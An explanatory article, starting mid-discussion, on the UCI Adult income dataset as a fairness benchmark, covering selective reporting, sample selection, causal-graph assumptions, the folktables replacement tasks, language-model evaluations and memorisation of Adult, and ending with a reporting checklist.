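The disparate impact remover, Feldman and colleagues' method, comes last for a similar reason. It changes the features but not the labels, so it cannot change measures based on labels. Oldfield and colleagues nevertheless interpret the unchanged scores as a sign that the method is insufficient by itself. A fair comparison would require training the same model on all four altered versions of the data and measuring its predictions. The framework can do this, but the paper reports post-training results only for reweighing, where the gaps narrowed across most cutoffs and accuracy stayed comparable.

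The ranking in the table is therefore exactly reproducible but misleading. Standardisation removes accidental differences between papers, but any fault in the standard affects everyone who uses it.

### Choosing after seeing the results

A researcher who can choose among many preparations can also choose the one that makes a new method look best. Suppose the new method is no better than its rival, so that each has an even chance of winning under any one preparation. If the researcher tries seven preparations and the results are independent, the chance that the new method wins at least once is

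1 − 0.5⁷ = 99.2%

In practice, the chance is lower because preparations of the same dataset give related results, but it is still well above 50%. If a paper reports only the winning set-up, readers can't tell whether its method won at the first attempt.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern call it "fairness hacking" when researchers deliberately choose the grouping or preprocessing that makes their results look better. The name comes from p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. The same thing can happen without bad faith. Someone whose method fails with five race categories may decide that the small groups are too noisy, merge them, and stop looking for problems once the result improves. Each step can be justified, and the paper may even give the justification. None of the studies described here measures how often this happens with Adult, and readers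 usually can't rule it out because the choices aren't fully documented.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Simson and colleagues ask authors to state which version of a dataset they used, what they predicted, which features and protected attributes they chose, and how they processed the data. They also ask for the processing code, even when the processed data are public, because the steps are hard to reconstruct from the finished table. The *Smallset Timelines* software helps explain those steps. It draws a few example rows before and after each one, colours cells to mark anything added, changed or deleted, and includes a caption for the reason.

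This would let another team repeat an experiment on Adult and try a different grouping, but it would not reveal preparations that the original researchers had tried and abandoned. Fixing the protocol before seeing any results solves that problem, provided the protocol covers the evaluation as well as the data. If only the loader is fixed, a researcher could still choose the measure, the classifier or the random split after seeing the results.

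A fixed protocol can also standardize a poor choice. If everyone adopted AIF360's White/Non-White grouping, results would be easier to compare across papers, but researchers couldn't tell whether their methods helped Black people. They can avoid this problem by reporting results for several ways of preparing the data, as Friedler and colleagues recommended in 2018 for cases where more than one is plausible. A multiverse analysis extends this to every plausible preparation.

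Testing many combinations of these choices can take relatively little computation. Changing only the evaluation requires no new training. In the health-insurance study, a random 1% of the 61,440 combinations was enough to identify the important decisions, and estimates from that sample had a correlation of 0.996 with those from the full set. That is about 600 runs, roughly as many as Schelter and colleagues made for one comparison of ways to handle missing values. For a paper on Adult, even a dozen combinations would help if the authors chose them in advance and reported how many of them ranked their method first.

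## What can results on Adult say about disparities in the world?

Suppose a paper reports that its method cut the demographic parity difference between men and women on Adult from 19 points to three. A reader might conclude that the method works on this dataset, that an ordinary classifier would treat men and women unequally if a bank used it, or that American employers pay men and women unequally. The experiment directly supports only the conclusion about the method. The other two may well be true, but they need different evidence:

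| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A method reduces a measured gap on Adult | Its results on test rows, next to those of an ordinary classifier |
| A model would treat groups unequally in use | A specific decision, the people who would face it, and what happens to them |
| Society pays groups unequally | A representative sample that records pay and time worked |

Ding and colleagues make a similar distinction about their own census datasets, including IPUMS Adult. Social scientists use census data to study inequality in income, jobs, education and housing. Ding and colleagues think this work should inform debates about discrimination by classifiers, but they built their datasets to test and compare fairness methods and to study how fairness measures relate to each other. In their datasheet, they advise against basing studies of inequality on these datasets alone. They also state that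 IPUMS Adult is for replication only, and that anyone with another purpose must request their own data from the IPUMS archive.

The gaps in Adult come from real people's answers to a careful survey, but whether they measure disparities in American society depends on who is in the dataset and what the label records.

### How selection changes a gap

The survey behind Adult excludes people in prisons and other institutions, and Becker's filters then removed anyone with no working hours or almost no income. This leaves out people who spent the whole year looking for a job. Suppose an employer considers 100 Black applicants for jobs that pay $60,000. It hires ten, and the 90 it rejects find no other work. Only the ten who were hired could appear in Adult, and all of them would have high incomes.

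Missing people don't always distort a gap. Imagine a population of 1,000 men, 400 of them with high incomes, and 1,000 women, 200 of them with high incomes. The true gap is 20 points. If all the men enter the sample, the gap inside it depends on which women do:

| Women who enter the sample | Number | Share with high incomes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 20% | 20 |
| Half, at random | 500 | 20% | 20 |
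| All with high incomes and half of the others | 600 | 33% | 7 |
| Half of those with high incomes and all of the others | 900 | 11% | 29 |

Losing half of the women at random doesn't change the gap, so the shortage of women in Adult isn't enough to distort it. The gap changes when the chance of entering depends on both sex and income. For each group, the effect is

odds in the sample = odds in the population × (entry rate with high income ÷ entry rate without)

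where the odds are the number of people with high incomes divided by the number without. The working-hours filter probably resembles the third row, because more women than men had no paid work and few people without work had high incomes. On its own, it would make the gap in Adult smaller than the gap among all adults.

### Where are the wives?

Husbands outnumber wives in the training file by more than eight to one. Different employment rates can't explain this, since most married women in the United States had paid work by 1994.

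The income filter is a more likely cause. YData's *census report* gives its original form as "AGI>100". AGI is adjusted gross income, a person's total income from taxable sources minus certain items, such as some retirement contributions. According to IPUMS CPS, interviewers didn't ask about it. The Census Bureau estimated it with a model that simulates tax returns. Most married couples file a joint return, according to the IRS, the US tax authority, and a joint return has one AGI for both spouses. If the Bureau put that amount on the husband's record and zero on the wife's, the filter would remove the wife even if she worked full time.

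The documentation doesn't make clear whether the Bureau did this. The IPUMS CPS entry for this variable, *UH_AGI_A1*, covers all persons but includes the note "value is from tax filing unit head". This could mean that only the head of each tax unit has an amount, or that both spouses have the head's amount, in which case working wives would have passed the filter. The first reading fits the eight-to-one ratio much better, but no source confirms that it explains the ratio.

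Adult's label probably comes from the same variable. The notes to the larger census dataset that Kohavi also helped create contrast its label, total personal income, with Adult's, adjusted gross income. For joint filers, "above $50,000" might therefore describe a couple's combined income. The rates in the training file are consistent with this:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 45% of 13,193 | 48% of 1,568 |
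| Everyone else | 9% of about 8,600 | 5% of about 9,200 |
| All | 31% of 21,790 | 11% of 10,771 |

In Adult, wives have high incomes slightly more often than husbands. This would be surprising if the label recorded each person's own pay, although the few wives in the file may be unusual.

The table also explains most of the gap between men and women, because husbands are 61% of the men and wives only 15% of the women. If wives were 61% of the women and the rates in the table stayed the same, the share of women with high incomes would be

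0.61 × 48% + 0.39 × 5% = 31%

which equals the men's share. This doesn't mean that men and women had equal pay, because the missing wives might have had different incomes from those in the file. But a gap that depends so heavily on which spouses are in the file is a poor estimate of unequal pay.

### Sex, age and race

*Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019) reports other signs of uneven selection. Women in Adult are much more likely than men to be in their early twenties. They are also more likely to be Black (14% of women in the training file, compared with 7% of men). A person's sex doesn't affect their race or date of birth, so the paper attributes these associations to sampling. The wives missing from the dataset could help explain them, because married women are older on average than unmarried women and less often Black.

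To remove the associations, Plečko and Meinshausen kept only White people and then, at each age, drew men at random to match the number of women. This left 26,052 people, or 13,026 of each sex. The sample includes all but one of the White women in Adult and fewer than half of the White men.

In this version, sex is unrelated to age and race. But the matching doesn't add back any missing wives, so the men are probably still far more likely to be married than the women. Researchers also can't use this version to study race.

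### What the arrows assume

Plečko and Meinshausen needed sex to be unrelated to age and race because their method relies on a causal graph. In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. Researchers use these graphs to divide the income gap between men and women into a direct effect of sex and indirect effects that pass through other variables. *Causal Multi-Level Fairness* (2020) uses a common graph for Adult, in which paths run from sex through marital status, education and work to income, with some paths marked as unfair.

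Using a graph like this requires assuming that each arrow points the right way and that no unmeasured factor affects two of the variables unless the analysis allows for it. It also requires assuming that selection into the dataset did not create the associations that the arrows are meant to explain. Calling a path unfair also requires a moral judgement. For example, *D-BIAS* (2022), which presents a tool for editing causal graphs, treats the effect of working hours on income as socially desirable but the effect of gender on working hours as undesirable.

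Plečko and Meinshausen's method uses the graph to estimate what a woman's record would contain if she were a man. If she has more education than 60% of the women, the method gives her the level that exceeds that of 60% of the men. It then adjusts variables further along the graph by finding her rank among women with similar education and giving her the value at that rank among men with her new level. Users can exempt a variable if they consider the effect of sex through it fair. The two acknowledge that no data can verify whether a woman would keep her rank if she were a man. In their tests on the matched data, no competing method was better on both accuracy and demographic parity.

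In a 2017 study, Zhang and colleagues estimated that sex had a direct effect on income of 0.025 and an indirect effect through marital status of 0.175, according to *Causal Inference with Conditional Front-Door Adjustment and Identifiable Variational Autoencoder* (2023). They concluded that there was significant indirect discrimination but no direct discrimination.

The counts of husbands and wives give a similar figure for the indirect effect. The share of men who are husbands is 46 points higher than the share of women who are wives, and husbands have high incomes 36 points more often than other men:

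0.46 × 0.36 = 0.17

The calculation treats the 46-point difference as an effect of sex on marriage. But every marriage in the United States in 1994 had one husband and one wife, so men and women in the population must have been married at similar rates. Most of the difference must come from which spouses the dataset includes. The estimated indirect discrimination may therefore result largely from this selection.

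The 2023 paper proposes a different graph for the same data. It attributes discrimination to an unmeasured stereotype held by other people, and treats marital status, education, hours and occupation as signs of that stereotype. In the other graph, marital status is a step between sex and income.

Researchers also disagree about the direction of individual arrows in their causal graphs. *IncomeSCM* (2024), which turns Adult into a simulator for testing causal methods, has education affecting marital status, while a similar graph from 2018 has marital status affecting education. Suppose the share of people with high incomes is 40 percentage points higher among married people than unmarried people, but only 35 points higher when comparing people with the same education. Assuming no other confounding, the total effect of marriage is 40 points if marriage affects education. If education affects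 marriage, the effect is 35 points, because the other five are due to education.

The survey's timing doesn't resolve such questions. According to ICPSR's *Current Population Survey*, the catalogue entry for the 1994 file, income is for the previous year, while personal details are as of the time of the survey. Someone who married in February 1994 is therefore recorded as married, with a 1993 income that the marriage could not have affected.

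Leaving out a variable also changes the answer. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) used only education and occupation to explain the difference in income between men and women. It found that the difference arose mainly because men and women with the same education had different occupations. Marriage accounted for most of the gap in Zhang and colleagues' study, but it could not be identified as a cause here because it wasn't in the causal graph.

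Grouping values can have a similar effect. *Fairness through Equality of Effort* (2019) reduced age, marital status, type of employer and working hours to two values each because the data were sparse. If hours were split at 40 and men in the upper group worked longer than women in that group, the resulting income difference could look like a direct effect of sex. The paper also reports 65,123 records, which is the size of Adult with the test file counted twice.

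### Can an algorithm find the arrows?

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer a causal graph from statistical patterns in data. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) applied three of them to the same columns of Adult. The PC algorithm found a direct arrow from sex to income, as well as indirect paths through marital status, household role, type of employer and hours. GES, which searches for the graph with the best statistical score, also found a direct arrow from sex to income but no path from race. FCI allows for unmeasured common causes, so it often leaves the direction of an arrow open. In its graph, marital status was the only one of the four personal characteristics studied (race, sex, age and marital status) with a fully directed path to income.

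Zanna and colleagues argue that the GES result shows only that this method found no path from race to income among these variables. An analyst who ran only GES might report that race has no effect on income, but Adult has no columns for discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to schools and jobs, any of which could link the two. Zanna and colleagues recommend publishing the assumptions, omissions and disagreements with the result, and accepting "unresolved" as a possible finding.

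Algorithms can also produce arrows that make no sense. In *D-BIAS*, automated discovery on Adult drew an arrow from marital status to gender, which the paper rejected because a cause has to come before its effect. The data alone can't always determine an arrow's direction, so researchers have to use outside knowledge. Many instead reuse a published graph, as *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) does after acknowledging that Adult's true graph is unknown. Agreement between such papers is weak evidence that the graph is right, because they may all have copied it from the same source.

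### What decision does the task represent?

Papers on Adult often use lending or hiring as an example, but the dataset's label records neither repayment nor performance at work. A bank can ask applicants for their income, but it needs to predict whether they will repay. Someone earning $40,000 with no debts may be a safer borrower than someone earning $60,000 with large ones. A classifier's true positive rate on Adult could therefore differ greatly from the share of reliable borrowers that a bank would approve.

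Annual income also differs from hourly pay. Two people who earn $20 an hour all year get different labels if one works 50 hours a week and makes $52,000 while the other works 40 and makes $41,600. Adult has no column for weeks worked, so even with the dollar amounts in IPUMS Adult, a researcher can't calculate what someone earned per hour. Annual income can also include interest, dividends and capital gains, which aren't pay.

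The label may also contain the unfairness that a researcher wants to detect. Suppose an employer pays a woman $45,000 for work it would pay a man $55,000 to do. Her label is "below $50,000", so a classifier that predicts "below" is correct. The equal opportunity difference excludes her because her label is negative, so a classifier could score zero, the ideal value, while reproducing her employer's decision.

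A researcher who wants to know how a model would treat people in practice would have to test it on the people who would face the decision. Results from a similar population may not carry over. Ding and colleagues found that a classifier they had adjusted to achieve demographic parity in one state could lose it in another, even though the data for both states came from the same survey.

### What Adult can still test

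These problems matter less when researchers are testing whether a method works as intended. If a method should give positive predictions to equal shares of men and women, a researcher can count the predictions on the test rows and measure how much accuracy the method lost. The count is valid whether the label describes one person's pay or a couple's tax return.

Results on Adult can also disprove a general claim. A clear failure on Adult would refute the claim that a method achieves parity on any table with two groups, though a success would support it only slightly. Ding and colleagues similarly conjecture that, on their census datasets, no method will beat a well-tuned classifier with a separate cutoff for each group. Anyone can test this by running another method on the same rows.

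Researchers can also test causal methods by generating data from a graph they already know. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025) does this with a partly artificial version of Adult, which keeps the 15 original variables but specifies how they affect each other, including direct arrows from sex and race to income. Whether a discovery algorithm finds those two arrows is a fair test of the algorithm, but finding them isn't evidence of discrimination in the United States, because the researchers put them in the graph.

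## Do newer datasets repair the faults, and should Adult still be used?

Researchers cannot add more Black women to Adult or ask its respondents new questions, so Ding and colleagues built five new prediction tasks from a larger survey and released them in folktables, a free Python package. Fairlearn's guide *Adult Census Dataset* notes that Ding and colleagues intend these tasks to replace Adult, but it still describes Adult as a popular benchmark.

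### Five tasks from a larger survey

The new data come from the American Community Survey (ACS). The Census Bureau sends it to about 3.5 million households a year, while the survey behind Adult covers about 60,000. Federal law requires people to answer the ACS, which keeps response rates high. For 2018, the five tasks are:

| Task | What the classifier predicts | Who is included | People | Same guess for everyone | Boosted trees |
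|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Workers over 16 with incomes of at least $100 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% right | 79.7% right |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance | Under 65 with incomes below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year ago | Young adults up to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | Has a job | Aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
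| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | Employed people over 16 | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

The package offers each task for all 50 states and Puerto Rico for every year from 2014 to 2018, which makes 255 datasets per task. Users can also combine states, define new tasks and set their own income threshold.

### What ACSIncome repairs

ACSIncome is the direct replacement for Adult, and it fixes some of the older dataset's faults but not others:

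| Fault in Adult | ACSIncome |
|---|---|
| Few people in small groups | 34 times as many people in 2018 |
| Only 24% of people are above a fixed threshold | 37% are above $50,000, and users can change the threshold |
| The label may describe a couple's income | The label is each person's own total income |
| "Husband" and "Wife" reveal sex | One value covers both |
| Five race values | Nine, including one for people of two or more races |
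| No column for Hispanic origin | Still none among its ten features |
| No people without working hours or income | Nearly the same filters |
| Only the United States | Still only the United States |
| The label isn't a lending or hiring decision | Still not |

ACSIncome's new label may matter as much as the extra people it includes. Adult's income filter may have removed many working wives because it relied on couples' tax returns. ACSIncome uses each person's own income for both the label and the filter, so a woman who earned $30,000 stays in the data whatever her husband earned.

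ACSIncome's larger sample makes many intersectional groups measurable. If Asian and Pacific Islander women made up the same share of ACSIncome as of Adult, there would be about 17,600 of them instead of 517. Testing on a fifth of them would give a margin of error below five percentage points for their true positive rate, even if the share with high incomes were no larger than in Adult. The smallest groups would still be hard to measure. A racial group that makes up one person in 10,000, as in the health-insurance data, would have fewer than 170 members.

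The filters still remove anyone who spent the year looking for work without finding any. ACSEmployment includes people without jobs, but it is a separate task with a different label.

More detailed race categories help only if researchers use them. Naidu codes the first of the nine race values as White and the other eight as Non-White. Naidu's sample comes from California, Texas and New York, so its Non-White group is a different mix from Adult's and the two White/Non-White gaps aren't comparable. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the White and Black people and splits age at 25.

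Researchers also leave much of the added data unused. Naidu drew a sample of 50,000 people, roughly the size of Adult, from about 843,000. Kenfack and colleagues used between 3,500 and 12,000 people per task and tested on a fifth of them. One of their eight states is Maine, where very few residents are Black, so a true positive rate for Black people there may depend on a handful of people.

### Results that change from state to state

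Ding and colleagues used data from every state to check whether a fairness result in one state holds in another. They trained boosted trees on ACSIncome in each state and applied the three interventions from their threshold experiment, aiming for equal rates of positive predictions for White and Black people. Zemel and colleagues' method reduced the gap by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. Hardt, Price and Srebro's method, which sets separate cutoffs for each group, lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others.

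Some of this variation probably comes from the population rather than the method. Suppose a classifier is always right, the share of Black people with high incomes is 20 points below the share of White people, and a method closes the gap by changing predictions only for Black people. The share of all predictions it gets wrong is then

Black people's share of the state's workers × 20 points

The loss is 0.4% of predictions if Black people are 2% of the workers, and 5% if they are 25%. A method's loss can therefore look small because a researcher tested it in a state with few Black residents.

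The researchers also trained classifiers on data from California, Texas, Indiana or New York and tested them on data from every other state. Accuracy and the parity gap could each rise or fall, with no obvious pattern. A classifier that satisfied parity in its training state could violate it in another, so developers would need to test again in each new state.

The year of the data made less difference. Classifiers trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate on each later year up to 2018, but their parity gaps barely changed, with or without an intervention. This is a fairly mild test, because the economy grew steadily over those four years.

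A national dataset also raises the question of where to intervene. A developer can train and adjust one model for the whole country or a separate one for each state. The table gives national accuracy and the White–Black parity gap in points for both approaches:

| Method | National model: accuracy | National model: gap | State models: accuracy | State models: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
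| Zemel and colleagues' method | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| Separate cutoffs for each group | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

Models trained separately for each state were about one percentage point more accurate at the same level of parity. But separate training improved the ordinary classifier just as much, so the gain doesn't come from where the intervention was applied. With either approach, achieving parity lowered accuracy by about two and a half percentage points.

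The two goals can also conflict. A model might predict high incomes for 50% of each racial group in one state and 30% of each in another. If most White people live in the first state and most Black people in the second, the two groups' national rates will differ even though each state has parity. Ding and colleagues argue that papers must specify which population an intervention is meant to equalise, and that few do.

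### More data, but no smaller gap

The gap in true positive rates between White and Black people was wider on a larger and more recent dataset. It was 11.5 percentage points on the reconstruction of Adult and 14.8 points on ACSIncome for 2018, where boosted trees correctly identified 66.5% of White people with high incomes and 51.7% of Black people with high incomes.

The apparent increase in the gap doesn't establish that classifiers became less fair between 1994 and 2018. The two datasets come from different surveys and have different columns, and $50,000 falls at a different point in each income distribution. The older figure is also imprecise, because a test set the size of Adult's has only about 200 Black people with high incomes. The margin of error on their true positive rate is about seven percentage points, twice the apparent increase. It is safer to conclude that the gap persisted.

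Ding and colleagues contrast this with image recognition. After researchers found that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on dark-skinned women, IBM collected more diverse photographs and reported a tenfold drop in its errors for that group. More photographs can help because a photograph usually contains enough information to identify the right answer. Ten facts about a worker don't determine their income, so a classifier will make some mistakes however many workers it learns from. With a larger sample, researchers can measure the resulting gap more precisely, but they can't remove it.

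### How researchers use Adult in 2026

Researchers now often use Adult as one of many tests. Kenfack and colleagues study tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on a very large number of tables. Given some labelled rows from a new table, such a model predicts the remaining labels without further training. They trained theirs on 300,000 artificial tables, picking a random column in each as the protected attribute and penalising the model for retaining information about it.

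They then evaluated the model on 120 ACS tasks, made from five labels, three protected attributes and eight states. They also used 12 tasks from six older datasets, including three from Adult, with sex, race and age as protected attributes. On those 12, one version of the model had an average demographic parity difference of 4.9 points, compared with 9.7 for TabPFN-2.5, a leading model without fairness training. Its accuracy averaged 75.2%, compared with 79.3% for TabPFN-2.5. Because these are averages, good results on the other datasets could offset a poor one on Adult.

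Naidu tested a proposed measure on both Adult and ACSIncome and got different results. The measure divides each group's share of positive predictions by the amount of overfitting in that group, a proxy for how easily an attacker could tell who was in the training data. On Adult, it differed clearly between men and women and between White and Non-White people at all but the strictest privacy settings, but on ACSIncome none of the differences was distinguishable from zero. A paper that tested only Adult could have presented the pattern as general. The ordinary parity gap between men and women was also about half as large on ACSIncome as on Adult, at 7.9 to 9.7 points.

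Other researchers turn each Adult row into text, such as "age is 40, occupation is Craft-repair", and ask a large language model to predict the missing income, usually after giving it a few solved examples. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) compared eight older fairness interventions with eight ways of making language models' predictions fairer. The main language model was GPT-4o-mini, which received 16 examples per prompt. The older interventions ran on four ordinary classifiers trained on 80% of the data.

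| Method | Accuracy (sex task) | Sex: demographic parity | Sex: equal opportunity | Race: demographic parity | Race: equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifiers | 84.9% | 18.1 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| Older interventions, average | 83.4% | 10.8 | 9.3 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 76.8% | 26.2 | 17.9 | 21.3 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fairness methods, average | 78.5% | 15.4 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 7.0 |

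The gaps are in percentage points. Without examples, the language model was barely more accurate than predicting "below $50,000" for everyone, and its parity gap between men and women was larger than the gap in the labels. The fairness methods helped, but on average they still did worse than the older interventions on every measure in the table.

These averages include some good individual results. One language-model method, which searches for the best set of examples, had gaps of 8.8 and 2.8 points for sex, with 81.7% accuracy. It was fairer than the average older intervention but less accurate.

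The researchers repeated the experiment on Adult alone with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and the older interventions still did better on average. When given no examples, GPT-5 was 83.3% accurate, but its true positive rates for men and women differed by 31.6 percentage points. Companies have since released stronger models, and the result may not hold for them. Training a language model on all the training rows worked better than prompting, but was not significantly fairer than the older methods.

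### Why balanced test sets look fairer

Li and colleagues noticed that earlier papers reporting better results for language models had used test sets with equal numbers of men and women, half of each with high incomes. To see how much this mattered, they tested the same methods on 512 people chosen this way and on 512 people drawn at random from Adult. In the random samples, the demographic parity difference was 138% larger and the equal opportunity difference 50% larger.

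The first increase is expected, because the parity gap depends partly on the gap in base rates, which balancing removes.

Balancing doesn't affect equal opportunity in the same way, because that measure is calculated only from people with high incomes. Sample size may explain much of the second increase. A random sample of 512 people from Adult has about 19 women with high incomes, while the balanced set has 128. If the true gap were zero, chance alone would produce an average absolute gap of about ten points in the random sample and five in the balanced one. So the balanced set gives a misleading parity gap but a more precise comparison of true positive rates.

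### Have language models memorised Adult?

Adult has been on the web since 1996, so language models have almost certainly been trained on copies of it. A model's score on Adult may therefore reflect memorized records instead of how well it would predict incomes for new people, a problem researchers call contamination.

In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recall datasets verbatim. In one test, they gave the model the first rows of a dataset's file and asked it to continue. In others, they asked for the row that follows a random passage, or for one unusual value missing from a row. Both models could continue Adult from its beginning, but there was no evidence that they had memorised random rows, probably because many online tutorials show only the opening rows. Neither model showed any recall of ACSIncome data from 2022, which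 were not yet public when their training data ended.

They then asked the models to predict incomes, given 20 examples. Renaming Adult's columns and rounding its numbers, which should make rows harder to recognise, reduced accuracy by two or three points. On ACSIncome the drop was about one point. Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so this is only slight evidence that memorisation inflated the scores on Adult. On a dataset of *Titanic* passengers, by contrast, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 96% to 80%.

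When the researchers removed all column names and natural units, GPT-4's accuracy on Adult fell from 81% to 63%, well below the 76% achieved by predicting a low income for everyone. The model seems to rely heavily on general knowledge about who earns more, which it can't apply without column names and units.

Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) used a later, more sensitive test in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*. They hid about three of Adult's columns in each selected row and asked models to choose the right values from five options. They also asked which of five rows was real. They counted a model as contaminated if it did significantly better than random guessing. All six models they classified met this standard on Adult, although verbatim tests had found nothing in 250 attempts per model.

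Beating random guessing is a low standard for a table like Adult. Someone who has never seen the dataset could do it by working out that a married man living with his wife has the value "Husband". Silvestri and colleagues accept that beating chance is weaker evidence than beating guesses informed by the columns' statistics. They did not measure how much contamination raises a model's scores.

Few researchers have checked for contamination. A review of this literature, *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026), found no contamination analysis in the papers it examined, including one on TabLLM, a method tested on Adult. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (November 2026) still cites the 2024 finding that recall of Adult is concentrated in the header and first rows.

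No published experiment seems to measure what memorisation does to the gaps between groups on Adult, but a simple model gives an idea. Suppose a language model recalls the labels of a share r of the test rows and predicts the rest as usual. Its measured true positive rate for a group is then

r + (1 − r) × usual rate

Suppose a model's usual true positive rates are 60% for men and 50% for women, and it has memorized the labels of one row in five. The measured rates are then 68% and 60%, so the equal opportunity difference falls from ten points to eight, although the model's predictions for new people are unchanged. Memorization also moves the demographic parity gap towards the gap in the labels, so a model whose usual predictions had no parity gap would appear to have one of 3.9 points. If the model had memorized a fifth of the men's rows and none of the women's, the equal opportunity difference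 would rise to 18 points.

The verbatim tests suggest that r is small for Adult. Knowledge of the dataset's overall patterns may matter more. A model that has learned how few women in Adult have high incomes might predict low incomes for women too readily. That could explain GPT-4o-mini's large gap when it is given no examples, but so could general associations between sex and pay.

### The case for and against retirement

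The main argument for keeping Adult is that researchers have tested fairness methods on it since 2009, so a new method can be compared with nearly all of its predecessors. The dataset is also small enough to process on a laptop. Its small size matters even more for testing language models, since a fifth of its complete rows takes about 9,000 prompts, while a fifth of ACSIncome would take about 333,000.

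Both advantages are smaller than they seem. Researchers who want a small dataset can draw a sample from ACSIncome, as Naidu did. Results are comparable only if researchers prepare the data in the same way, and recent papers on Adult differ even in the number of rows. Switching to folktables wouldn't solve that by itself. Its 255 datasets per task and adjustable threshold give researchers more ways to differ and more chances to pick a favourable version after seeing the results.

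The case against using Adult is strongest when a finding depends on the dataset's peculiarities. Classifiers trained on it are more accurate for women and Black people mainly because so few people in these groups earn more than the income threshold, and Naidu's pattern did not reappear in newer data. Adult's age matters less for testing whether an algorithm works than for describing today's workforce. But contamination gets harder to rule out with each new language model, and nobody can replace Adult's rows. The Census Bureau publishes new ACS data every year, so a researcher can build a test from records published after a model's training ended, as Bordt and colleagues did.

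Ding and colleagues titled their paper "Retiring Adult", but they describe their minimum aim as reducing the field's overreliance on the dataset. Silvestri and colleagues ask researchers who use contaminated datasets to disclose the problem and make weaker claims, not to discard the data. That seems the right balance. Adult is still useful for finding bugs and reproducing older results, but a paper whose only evidence comes from Adult gives readers little reason to expect the same result on other datasets.

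### A reporting checklist

The following list combines published recommendations with the problems specific to Adult. Anyone who still uses the dataset should report:

1. The source and version of the file, the number of rows left after each step, and what happened to the question marks. Simson and colleagues ask for this information along with the processing code.
2. Every column the model received and how it was encoded, including whether relationship, marital status and the survey weight were among them.
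3. The groups compared, the reason for any merging or cut point, and the number of people with high incomes in each group's test data.
4. Separate results for the most detailed groups the data can support, with confidence intervals, as Wang and colleagues recommend.
5. The formula for each fairness measure, next to the model's accuracy, its share of positive predictions in each group and the groups' base rates.
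6. Results at several income thresholds, using the dollar amounts in IPUMS Adult.
7. The random splits, the tuning given to each method, and every preparation tried, including those that made the new method look worse.
8. Results on at least one newer dataset, with its state and year. Ding and colleagues also ask authors to specify the population in which they applied an intervention.
9. For language models, the exact prompt format, the results of memorisation tests, and whether the test set kept Adult's natural proportions or balanced them.
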